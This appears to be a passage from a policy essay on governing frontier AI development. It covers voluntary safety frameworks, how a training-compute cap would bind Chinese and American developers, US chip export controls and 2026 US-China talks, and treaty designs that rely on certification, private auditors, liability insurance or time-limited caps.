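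This promise was strong, but nobody could enforce it. Companies set their own thresholds and judged whether they had reached them. By March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of the 20 that had signed. The following month OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published details of the safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and there was no body to settle the dispute.

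The Seoul pledge did have an effect, but through legislation. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The idea began with the companies, and the legislature made it binding without a treaty. The White House Accord, also a voluntary pledge, might become law in the same way if Congress takes it up.

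### Would the companies capture it?

The main objection to giving developers a formal role is that they would use it to write rules that suit themselves. ICANN gives some reason for concern. It gets most of its money from fees that registries and registrars pay, and their representatives can block new duties. In 2019 it removed price caps from .org, a domain popular with charities, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. A few months later, the domain's non-profit operator agreed to a sale to a private equity firm. ICANN's process let its board block the sale, and the board did so in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general, who has legal power over charities, urged it to.

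Companies would probably find it easier to capture rule-making in AI than at ICANN, which deals with hundreds of registries and thousands of registrars, many of them small and competing with one another. Perhaps five to ten companies build frontier AI, few enough to agree on a threshold informally, and they employ most of the people who understand the newest models. Campaign groups would struggle to match them, even with an equal number of seats, because each company could assign a paid team to every working group.

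Some rules would make capture harder. ICANN allows each company at most one person on its council at a time. An AI body could also copy the labour organisation's ratio, so that developers could be outvoted, or it could bar them from voting on the thresholds that apply to their own models. But governments can capture a body too. Companies have no vote in the Kimberley Process, and its members still could not agree to count diamonds that fund a government's violence as conflict diamonds.

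## Would a treaty weigh differently on Chinese and American developers?

A cap on training runs would be worded the same for every party, but very different governments would apply it to companies. Beijing supervises frontier training less closely than many people assume, and Congress could take more power over American developers than they assume without breaching the Constitution. Both points are missing from the common view that a cap would change little in China, because the state already directs developers there, and a great deal in the United States, because the state mostly does not.

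### What the Chinese state can already do

The Chinese state controls the release of chatbots through a filing system. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people (article 17). The rule covers practically every chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, counted 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. Officials test the models and a company waits for their acceptance before it launches, so filing works as a licence rather than a notification.

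A technical standard requires the company to test its model using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must answer acceptably at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000, and must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. Many of the questions concern politics, because the measures require output to uphold "core socialist values". A model that is good at designing pathogens could still pass these tests.

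The measures do not cover AI that a company develops without offering it to the public in China (article 2). They make no official responsible for approving training runs, and they require no filing for a model that stays in-house. On paper, Chinese regulators therefore have much the same gap in authority as the European Commission.

The Communist Party also works inside companies. Its constitution requires a party organisation wherever three or more full members work, and company law obliges firms to accommodate its activities. In state-owned enterprises the party committee decides major questions. In private firms its formal role is to see that the company follows the law and party policy, which can let it influence decisions but not vote on them. The legal scholars Lin and Milhaupt found in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) that most listed state-owned firms in China had written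 the party's role into their charters, but only a small minority of listed private firms had.

Since 2021 the Chinese state has also bought special management shares, usually 1 per cent of a subsidiary that runs news or video services. Its stake in ByteDance's main domestic company came with one of three board seats. A fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Like Washington's golden share in US Steel, these holdings give the state far more influence than their size suggests, though that influence seems aimed mainly at content.

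Beijing can also stop people, technology and companies from leaving China, and it has not needed an AI law to do so. In 2020 it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms, which gave it a veto over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. American newspapers reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States and that some DeepSeek staff could not travel freely. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore.

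### Private owners under uneven control

Most of China's leading developers are privately owned, and the state's hold on them varies.

| Developer | Main owners | Known state foothold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who held about 84 per cent in early 2025 | No state shareholder known at that time |
| Alibaba | Investors in New York and Hong Kong | Special share in a subsidiary |
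| ByteDance | Global investors, its founder and staff | Special share and a board seat in a subsidiary |
| Moonshot AI | Its founders and venture investors, including Alibaba | None prominent |
| Zhipu AI | Founders, investors and, since January 2026, Hong Kong shareholders | City government funds among its backers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A public research institute | The state funds it and sets its mission |

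Ownership may be a poor guide to how much control the state has over a Chinese developer. Milhaupt and Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that large Chinese firms, state-owned or private, depend on the state in similar ways for market access and subsidies and carry out its policies. Even a founder with 84 per cent of the shares needs electricity, chips, an operating permit and a passport, all of which the state can restrict.

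However, the state doesn't always get what it wants from companies that depend on it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs failed, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Beijing also doesn't always know what its companies are doing, as when some kept making CFC-11 for years after the ban.

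A treaty would therefore place new obligations on the Chinese state. Officials can already use an informal order to stop a training run they have heard about, but to enforce a cap they would need to know about every large run, including those a provincial government would rather protect because it paid for the data centre. Regulators who now check political content would have to learn to test for dangerous capabilities. The state would also lose the freedom to urge a favoured company past the limit.

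Foreign inspection would depart further from current practice. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. DeepSeek could hardly open its training records to an international agency without state approval. Beijing would have to let the inspectors in, and would probably send officials to accompany them.

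### Consent, warrants and compensation

An American president can sign a treaty, but ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more votes than it needed, with 28 conditions attached. An AI treaty would probably not take effect as domestic law by itself, so both houses of Congress would then have to pass an implementing law.

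Majorities in both houses of Congress can also approve an international agreement, as they did in 1972 with the first US-Soviet limits on offensive missiles. A president may act alone if existing statutes give him the powers needed to carry out the agreement. This is quick, but the next president can withdraw just as easily. The United States joined the Paris Agreement on climate change by executive action in 2016 and has since left it, returned and left again.

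The Fourth Amendment's warrant rule would slow inspections of American developers but not prevent them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to search a plumbing and electrical business. Such warrants are easier to get than criminal ones because the agency only has to show that it chose the site under a reasonable general plan. The Court has also allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining. Frontier AI isn't one of them, although a licensing law with regular inspections could help make it one.

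The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and this protects companies mainly against the heavier degrees of control:

- If officials seized model weights or a data centre, the government would almost certainly owe compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court applied the rule even to raisins that growers had to hand over under a scheme to support prices.
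- A forced disclosure of trade secrets can be a taking if the government had promised to keep them confidential, under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). An inspection regime would need strong secrecy rules for this reason alone.
- A ban on training above some level would probably cost the government nothing. When Kansas prohibited alcohol, a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value asked for compensation and lost, in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887).

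The president also cannot seize companies without authority from Congress. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them.

American law therefore makes it more expensive for the government to take custody of frontier AI than to regulate it. Congress could license every large training run, cap compute and send in inspectors with warrants, and developers would have few constitutional objections beyond free speech, which might protect publishing research or code. A treaty that needed only those powers would meet more resistance in the Senate than in the courts.

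### Carol Bond's chemicals

The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled on an unusual prosecution under a law implementing a treaty. The defendant, Carol Anne Bond, was a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, ordered another toxic chemical from Amazon, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob over several months. The friend noticed the powder nearly every time and suffered one minor burn to her thumb.

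Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law forbids anyone to use a "chemical weapon", which it defines as practically any toxic chemical not used for a peaceful purpose. Read literally, it covered her, but all nine justices sided with her in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them that Congress must speak clearly if it wants a law implementing a treaty to reach a local crime that state police can handle. He thought the countries that negotiated the convention would have been surprised to see the law applied to an assault like hers.

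The other three justices would have gone further. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas argued that a treaty cannot give Congress powers it otherwise lacks, which would mean overruling *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a precedent the majority left in place.

*Bond* poses little danger to a law on frontier training. A company that buys chips from Taiwan, trains in Texas and sells nationwide is engaged in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The decision matters more for small, local cases. If Congress implemented a treaty banning "any further training of a restricted model," a court might well decide that Congress did not clearly intend to cover a graduate student in Ohio who spent a weekend adapting one on a borrowed computer. She would go free, and other governments could still complain that the United States had broken its promise. Negotiators who want to cover such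 cases would have to write numerical thresholds into the treaty, and Congress would have to copy them into the statute.

| Treaty duty | What it would add in China | What it would add in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Tests of dangerous capabilities beside the existing content checks | A legal duty where testing is now voluntary |
| Approval of large training runs | A formal procedure, where informal orders now do the work | A new power that needs a statute |
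| Foreign inspectors | Access that the state has to grant | Access that needs a warrant if the company refuses |
| Custody of weights | Probably little legal difficulty | Compensation, and authority from Congress |

### Can each side believe the other?

The United States finds it hard to commit to treaties, but other countries can check its compliance fairly easily. A ratified treaty leaves a public record of hearings, votes and published rules. Breaches also tend to come out, because newspapers print leaks, employees sue, and California's 2025 frontier AI law protects staff who report catastrophic risks. The Chinese government could learn a good deal about American compliance from the press.

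China's leadership can commit the whole state to a treaty quickly, without needing a Senate's consent. But Washington would have less evidence of Chinese compliance than Beijing would have of American compliance, because China censors its press, its state secrets law is broad, and an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden training run would be taking a serious risk. American negotiators would therefore want more cameras, chip counts and site visits than Chinese negotiators would, and Beijing would see that as a demand for one-sided access. Moscow made the same complaint about atomic inspections in 1946.

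The legal protections of American companies could look like cheating to other countries. If a developer turned inspectors away until a judge issued a warrant a few days later, Chinese officials might suspect it of deleting evidence in the meantime. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention handles this problem, but its inspectors look for chemicals, which are harder to get rid of than files.

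Each side also has reason to suspect the other's motives, because a cap set today would preserve the current American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said in May that he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead, and he spoke of putting American best practices in place and rolling them out to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably take that as an offer to make China's second place permanent. American developers would give up more in absolute terms, since they would reach the cap first.

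### Open weights

Chinese developers partly make up for their government's secrecy by publishing models. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model of December 2024 gave the number of chips (2,048) and the hours they ran, which Epoch AI used to estimate that training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have also published weights. Outsiders can test an open model, and if it performs far better than its declared compute would explain, they have at least a reason to ask questions. But a developer chooses what to publish and is not obliged to mention a larger model that it kept private.

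Publishing a model's weights also makes a cap on training harder to enforce. When the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic could switch it off because it held the only weights. Nobody can do that with DeepSeek V3, which thousands of people have downloaded. They can keep training it, and small amounts of extra training are hard to detect. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, an owner could keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At an effective speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, they could add the draft's limit of 10^23 operations to a downloaded model in about six months.

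Developers can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. A cap on computing operations would not prevent distillation, so it would hold back the leading developers more than those copying them.

Which developers a treaty affects most thus depends on the rules it contains. A power to withdraw models would most affect American companies, which mostly sell access to models they keep. Requiring developers to pass a test before publishing weights would most affect Chinese companies, many of which win users abroad by publishing theirs. Negotiators could balance the two rules. Without the test, Washington would be restricting models that customers could replace with Chinese ones they can download for free.

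### Chip controls already bear on one side

The United States already limits Chinese developers' computing power without a treaty or the Chinese government's agreement. In November 2026 it extended its controls from chips to the use of chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in a 15 November press release that existing restrictions must not be circumvented "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

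Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in, say, Malaysia. Suppliers now need an American licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner later rents them to such a company. Operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

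The threshold is low. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's estimate that it equals about 750 H100 chips. At the same effective speed, those chips would need:

- about 39 days for 10^24 operations
- about 13 months for 10^25
- more than ten years for 10^26

A Chinese developer without a licence could not rent enough computing power at one such site to train a frontier model. It also could not easily combine several sites, since linked data centres count as one. It can still train on chips inside China, including Huawei's and any Nvidia H200s that both governments let it buy. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the H200 remained the best chip available to China under licence and that Chinese orders had been scarce, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

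American firms carry some of the burden, mostly as paperwork, but no American developer faces a limit on its own training. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, though recipients with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are made. The rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

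The department may have exceeded its powers. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the department thought it needed a new statute. If a court ruled that the department had exceeded its powers, the foreign data centres and their Chinese customers would benefit from a limit on government power that Chinese companies do not have at home.

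Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for a verified cap on training, which would give Beijing a concrete reason to sign. But Beijing may refuse to discuss limits on training while the United States is already restricting its supply of chips. American negotiators have so far kept the two subjects separate.

### The talks of 2026

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and chip controls were left out (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, the two presidents approved the incident channel and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at their Washington summit, which ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models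 before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it while Treasury Secretary Bessent was preparing the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, and the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

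The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but mentions no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. President Biden and Xi had said something similar about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

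Neither government has published anything from these meetings that puts a duty on developers. The military understanding concerns what armed forces do, and would affect companies only through defence contracts. In the United States that effect would be odd, because the understanding resembles one of the two restrictions over which the Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic. The exchange of testing methods would depend on what companies let testers see.

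Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but in the same week he declared his opposition to any "globalist" rules. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

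## Which treaty designs would leave development in private hands, and what would they give up?

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any duties for their AI developers, and both might find it easier to accept a treaty that let companies run their own training. Such a treaty could certify governments instead of approving models, rely on private auditors, or make developers pay for the harm they cause. It could also limit what governments may take from the companies. Most of these ideas have long been used in aviation and shipping, and two of Europe's worst oil spills happened under the shipping arrangements.

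### Certifying governments

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose own regulation met agreed standards, rather than certifying firms or AI projects. Other countries could ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries and refuse to sell them specialised chips. A developer would answer only to its national regulator and, unlike a seabed miner, would sign no contract with the international body.

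GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, names the international aviation and maritime organisations as models. American aviation policy shows how the pressure works. In May 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation regulator. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the agency restored the rating in September 2023. The airlines had not failed any test, so they had a strong reason to press their government for a better regulator.

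The same pressure would be hard to apply to the United States, which has the most frontier developers. If the organisation refused to certify it, members would have to ban goods made with American AI, which by now could include almost any product. Customs officers could not enforce the ban, because they cannot tell by inspecting a water pump, for example, which model helped to design it.

Also, few governments would qualify for certification at first. Even the EU, which has clear powers over finished models, cannot refuse a company permission to train one. A certifier would have to either fail nearly every government or set standards so low that certification meant little.

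The plan covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence agencies. Similar exemptions recur across the AI laws that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys. A country could keep its certificate while its army trained a larger model than any company was allowed to train, and a rival would worry about that model most.

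### Auditors whom the company pays

Shipping relies heavily on private inspectors. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, the country where a ship is registered must survey it and issue its safety certificates. The country may delegate the surveys to classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, which the shipowner usually chooses and pays. But the government must "fully guarantee" the completeness and efficiency of the surveys, so it remains responsible for them.

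The *Erika*, an ageing tanker under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. RINA, an Italian classification society, had kept the ship's certificates in force. French courts convicted RINA over the pollution, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. As a further safeguard, ports inspect foreign ships and can detain dangerous ones even if their certificates are valid. European ports also publish records of how ships certified by each society perform, which makes it harder for a society to keep selling certificates on lax terms.

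Three American state laws of 2026 bring private auditors into AI. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues a developer, an audit done to the agency's standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The amendments on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the first version would have let approved private bodies certify models. Courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature dropped that presumption, which removed most of a developer's reason to volunteer.

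From January 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from selling an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without joining a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit and includes a general ban on conflicts of interest.

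Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations must hire an independent auditor every year. Failure can cost them $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audit largely measures a company against its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

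| | Ship surveys | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm accept an inspection? | Yes | No | Yes, every year |
| Who chooses and pays the inspector? | Usually the shipowner | The developer | The developer |
| What is the standard? | Treaty rules and the society's own | Criteria that the state will publish | The law and the developer's own framework |
| What happens after a bad result? | The ship can lose its certificates and its right to sail | It may count against the developer in court | Publication, and possibly fines |

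The Illinois system also withholds some information from the state. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor unredacted documents but lets the company forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. State officials receive a redacted report. The private auditor would therefore know more about the developer than the government does, which suits a company that fears leaks or political interference but would not suit a government that has promised other countries to find violations.

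Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn of two common failures. The certificate may not reflect what a company does, or the scheme may work as designed without achieving its purpose. The *Erika* is an example of the first. The Illinois audits are more vulnerable to the second, since a perfect score shows only that a company kept promises it wrote itself.

Auditors also have limited tools. Scholefield and colleagues relay an argument from the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon, but a model that answers them well may still be harmless. Auditors could therefore clear weak models fairly confidently but would struggle to judge strong ones, which matter more. Even a reassuring result can mislead, because rewording a test can greatly change a model's score.

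### Making developers pay for the damage

Governments could also leave development to firms and make them pay when something goes wrong. Governments did this for oil spills after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Under a 1969 convention, which they replaced with a stronger version in 1992, a tanker's registered owner is liable even if nobody was at fault. Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or similar security, and victims can sue the insurer directly. Member states turn away tankers that lack a certificate of cover.

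Owners got a limit on their liability in return. For a tanker of 50,000 gross tons, a measure of a ship's size, the limit works out as follows in special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account:

- 4.51 million for the first 5,000 tons
- 45,000 further tons × 631 = 28.4 million
- a total of 32.9 million, or roughly $45 million

A separate fund, which oil importers pay for, covers part of any loss above the shipowner's limit. Both were far too small when the *Prestige* sank off north-west Spain in 2002. The owner's limit was about €23 million and the fund raised the total to about €172 million, but Spanish courts later put the country's losses at well over €1 billion.

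An AI convention could require developers to buy insurance before training or releasing a large model. Regulators would do little more than check the insurance certificate, while insurers would want to see a developer's security and safety tests before setting a price. If every insurer refused, the developer could not proceed, so private insurers would hold something like a licensing power.

An AI treaty that copied the oil convention too closely would often excuse developers when someone deliberately misused their models. The oil convention excuses a shipowner when a third party caused all the damage on purpose, which is rare at sea. But much of the harm that people fear from AI would be deliberate, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital's computers.

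Liability works worst for the largest dangers. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and no insurer could pay for a pandemic. A company that would go bankrupt after a $20 billion accident loses no more from a $2 trillion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. A right to claim damages also wouldn't reassure a government that feared a rival would gain a decisive military advantage from its model.

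### Promises from governments to companies

A treaty can protect companies from the governments that carry it out. Nuclear safeguards agreements already require the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets it learns during inspections. An AI treaty could also bar parties from using inspections to obtain model weights or taking custody of a developer's models as a way of complying, and require any government that broke these rules to compensate the company.

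If a treaty promised to leave AI development in private hands, somebody would have to enforce that promise. Foreign governments would have little interest in defending a rival country's company, so the company would need its own right to sue. Investment treaties provide one, but normally only against a foreign government. The European Convention on Human Rights lets firms sue their own governments. In 2014 its court ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up through tax claims, but Russia has not paid. Governments might also insist on an exception for emergencies so that they could quickly secure a dangerous model, and that is when companies would most need the protection.

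A time limit would stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent by neglect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a cap on training compute might end. He reviewed eight treaties, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none included conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered a single country that wanted to leave.

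Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and he wants members to have time to respond if an outsider starts building one.

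The cap's end date would give developers something to plan for, which is also a weakness. Finke acknowledges that a company that expected the cap to end could spend the fifth year buying chips and preparing an enormous training run. Companies would also have good reason to lobby hard around the renewal date.

The conditions for relaxing the cap would determine who returned to the frontier. Finke discusses one condition, the creation of a single global AI project, with everyone else still under the cap. Private developers would gain nothing from that relaxation, because only a public monopoly could exceed the cap. If the condition were a safety test that any laboratory could pass, private developers could compete at the frontier again.

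When a treaty lapses, the domestic statute implementing it normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it, so an expiry date in the treaty alone would not free developers from the restrictions. Governments that wanted to reassure developers would have to put the same expiry date in the implementing law, and could promise one another to do so.

### One training run under two regimes

A hypothetical developer, Tarnfield, wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. At an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the run needs about 87,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $420 million.

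Suppose first that Tarnfield's government has a certificate from an organisation like the one Trager and colleagues propose, and requires a private auditor's approval for any training run above 10^26 operations. Tarnfield notifies the regulator and picks an auditor from a licensed list. The auditor checks Tarnfield's security and testing plans and approves the run, and training begins in a data centre Tarnfield chose. On day 60, a test suggests the model could help an amateur disable a city's water supply, and the auditor suspends its approval. Tarnfield can fix the problem or appeal to the regulator, but it may not switch to a more lenient auditor.

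If the pause lasts 20 days, the idle chips cost Tarnfield about $84 million, which gives it a strong incentive to pressure the auditor, who depends on Tarnfield for its next contract. Once the auditor signs again, Tarnfield finishes the model, keeps the weights and decides when to release it. The international organisation may never hear of the episode, because it reviews the regulator's work later and might not pick this case.

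Suppose instead that the treaty caps every private run at 10^26 operations and allows larger ones only in government facilities with an international agency's consent. Tarnfield could train a model with a third of the compute it wanted. To use more, it has to persuade its government to apply to the agency. If the agency agrees, Tarnfield's engineers work in a state-run building under officials' orders. On day 60 the same test result comes in, and the officials stop the run. The government keeps the half-trained weights, and Tarnfield cannot appeal unless the treaty provides a court.

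| Decision | Certified state with a licensed auditor | International cap with state custody |
|---|---|---|
| May the run start? | The auditor, under the regulator's standards | The international agency, if the government applies |
| Where does it take place? | Tarnfield | The government |
| Must it stop on day 60? | The auditor, then the regulator on appeal | The officials in charge of the site |
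| Who holds the weights? | Tarnfield | The government |
| When does the model come out? | Tarnfield, once the auditor signs | The government, within the agency's limits |
| What do rival governments learn? | Whether the regulator passed its last review | What international inspectors see at the site |

A treaty can cap computing without giving states custody of the models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency agree computing limits, which would take legal force in member countries, and that hardware report its use to the agency. Under that plan, Tarnfield could keep its own data centre and its government would not have the weights, but Tarnfield still could not train the model it wanted.

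### What rivals could trust

The lighter designs suit safety standards, security rules and incident reports, where most mistakes are survivable. If a lax auditor misses a flaw, the developer can often correct it after release, and regulators can learn from the case. Countries that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to exchange incident reports. Companies also gain, since one certificate that many countries accept is cheaper than separate tests for each country.

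A hard cap between rivals is much more demanding. If the certifying organisation reviewed each country every three years, a developer could finish about ten 100-day training runs between reviews. Beijing would also have little faith in an auditor whom an American company had chosen and the American government had licensed. Third-country auditors would help, but they would still need timely access to data centres and the right records. The design would then include most of the verification system that the heavier regimes need, although the developer would keep its models.

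A halt would leave auditors with even less to do. They can judge whether a training run meets a safety standard, but under a halt inspectors would only need to check whether anybody is training a large model at all. They can do much of that by monitoring chips and power use, without taking over any company. Enforcement is harder, because an audit report or a lawsuit would come too late to stop a forbidden run. Some government would need the power to shut it down immediately.

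Private ownership could survive a cap enforced by frequent foreign inspections and a government able to stop a training run. Developers would give up some secrecy and their largest projects. They might keep more freedom than that suggests. Finke expects AI progress to continue under a compute cap, though more slowly, as companies find better algorithms and data. But the parties would then have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same protection.

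### Is a private auditor just a licensing office?

Critics could reply that the auditor in the first regime is in effect a licensing officer who charges a fee. Tarnfield cannot start without the auditor's signature, the auditor cannot sign without a state licence, and the regulator writes the standards. In the United States, where no federal agency now has a clear standing power to refuse a training run, that would be a real shift of control. The reply is right about that regime, and it also applies to the plan of Trager and colleagues, who describe it as extending "a standards, licensing, and liability regime" to the whole world.

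The argument is less convincing about the other designs. An Illinois auditor can embarrass a developer and expose it to a fine, but cannot stop it from training or releasing a model. A liability convention leaves those decisions to the developer and its insurer. These schemes add rules and some monitoring, but they would count as licensing only if a missing signature or certificate could stop the work.

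Such rules could still become approval requirements. Belfield expects notification rules to develop this way, and compares advance approval of training runs to the permission companies already need for rocket launches and certain dangerous biology experiments. Illinois could create an approval requirement with one amendment that made a clean audit a condition of release.

How much control a licence takes from a developer also depends on the grounds on which the regulator can refuse it. If the regulator had to accept any run that met a published standard, Tarnfield would know in advance what it had to do, and a court could check whether the regulator had followed the rules. A regulator that could refuse a run because it seemed unwise would have far more power, whether or not private auditors did the reviewing.

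The power to change the standard matters as much. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want governments to revise compute thresholds every couple of months. A developer could plan a training run in March that needed no approval, rent the chips, and find in May that the run now needed an auditor's approval.
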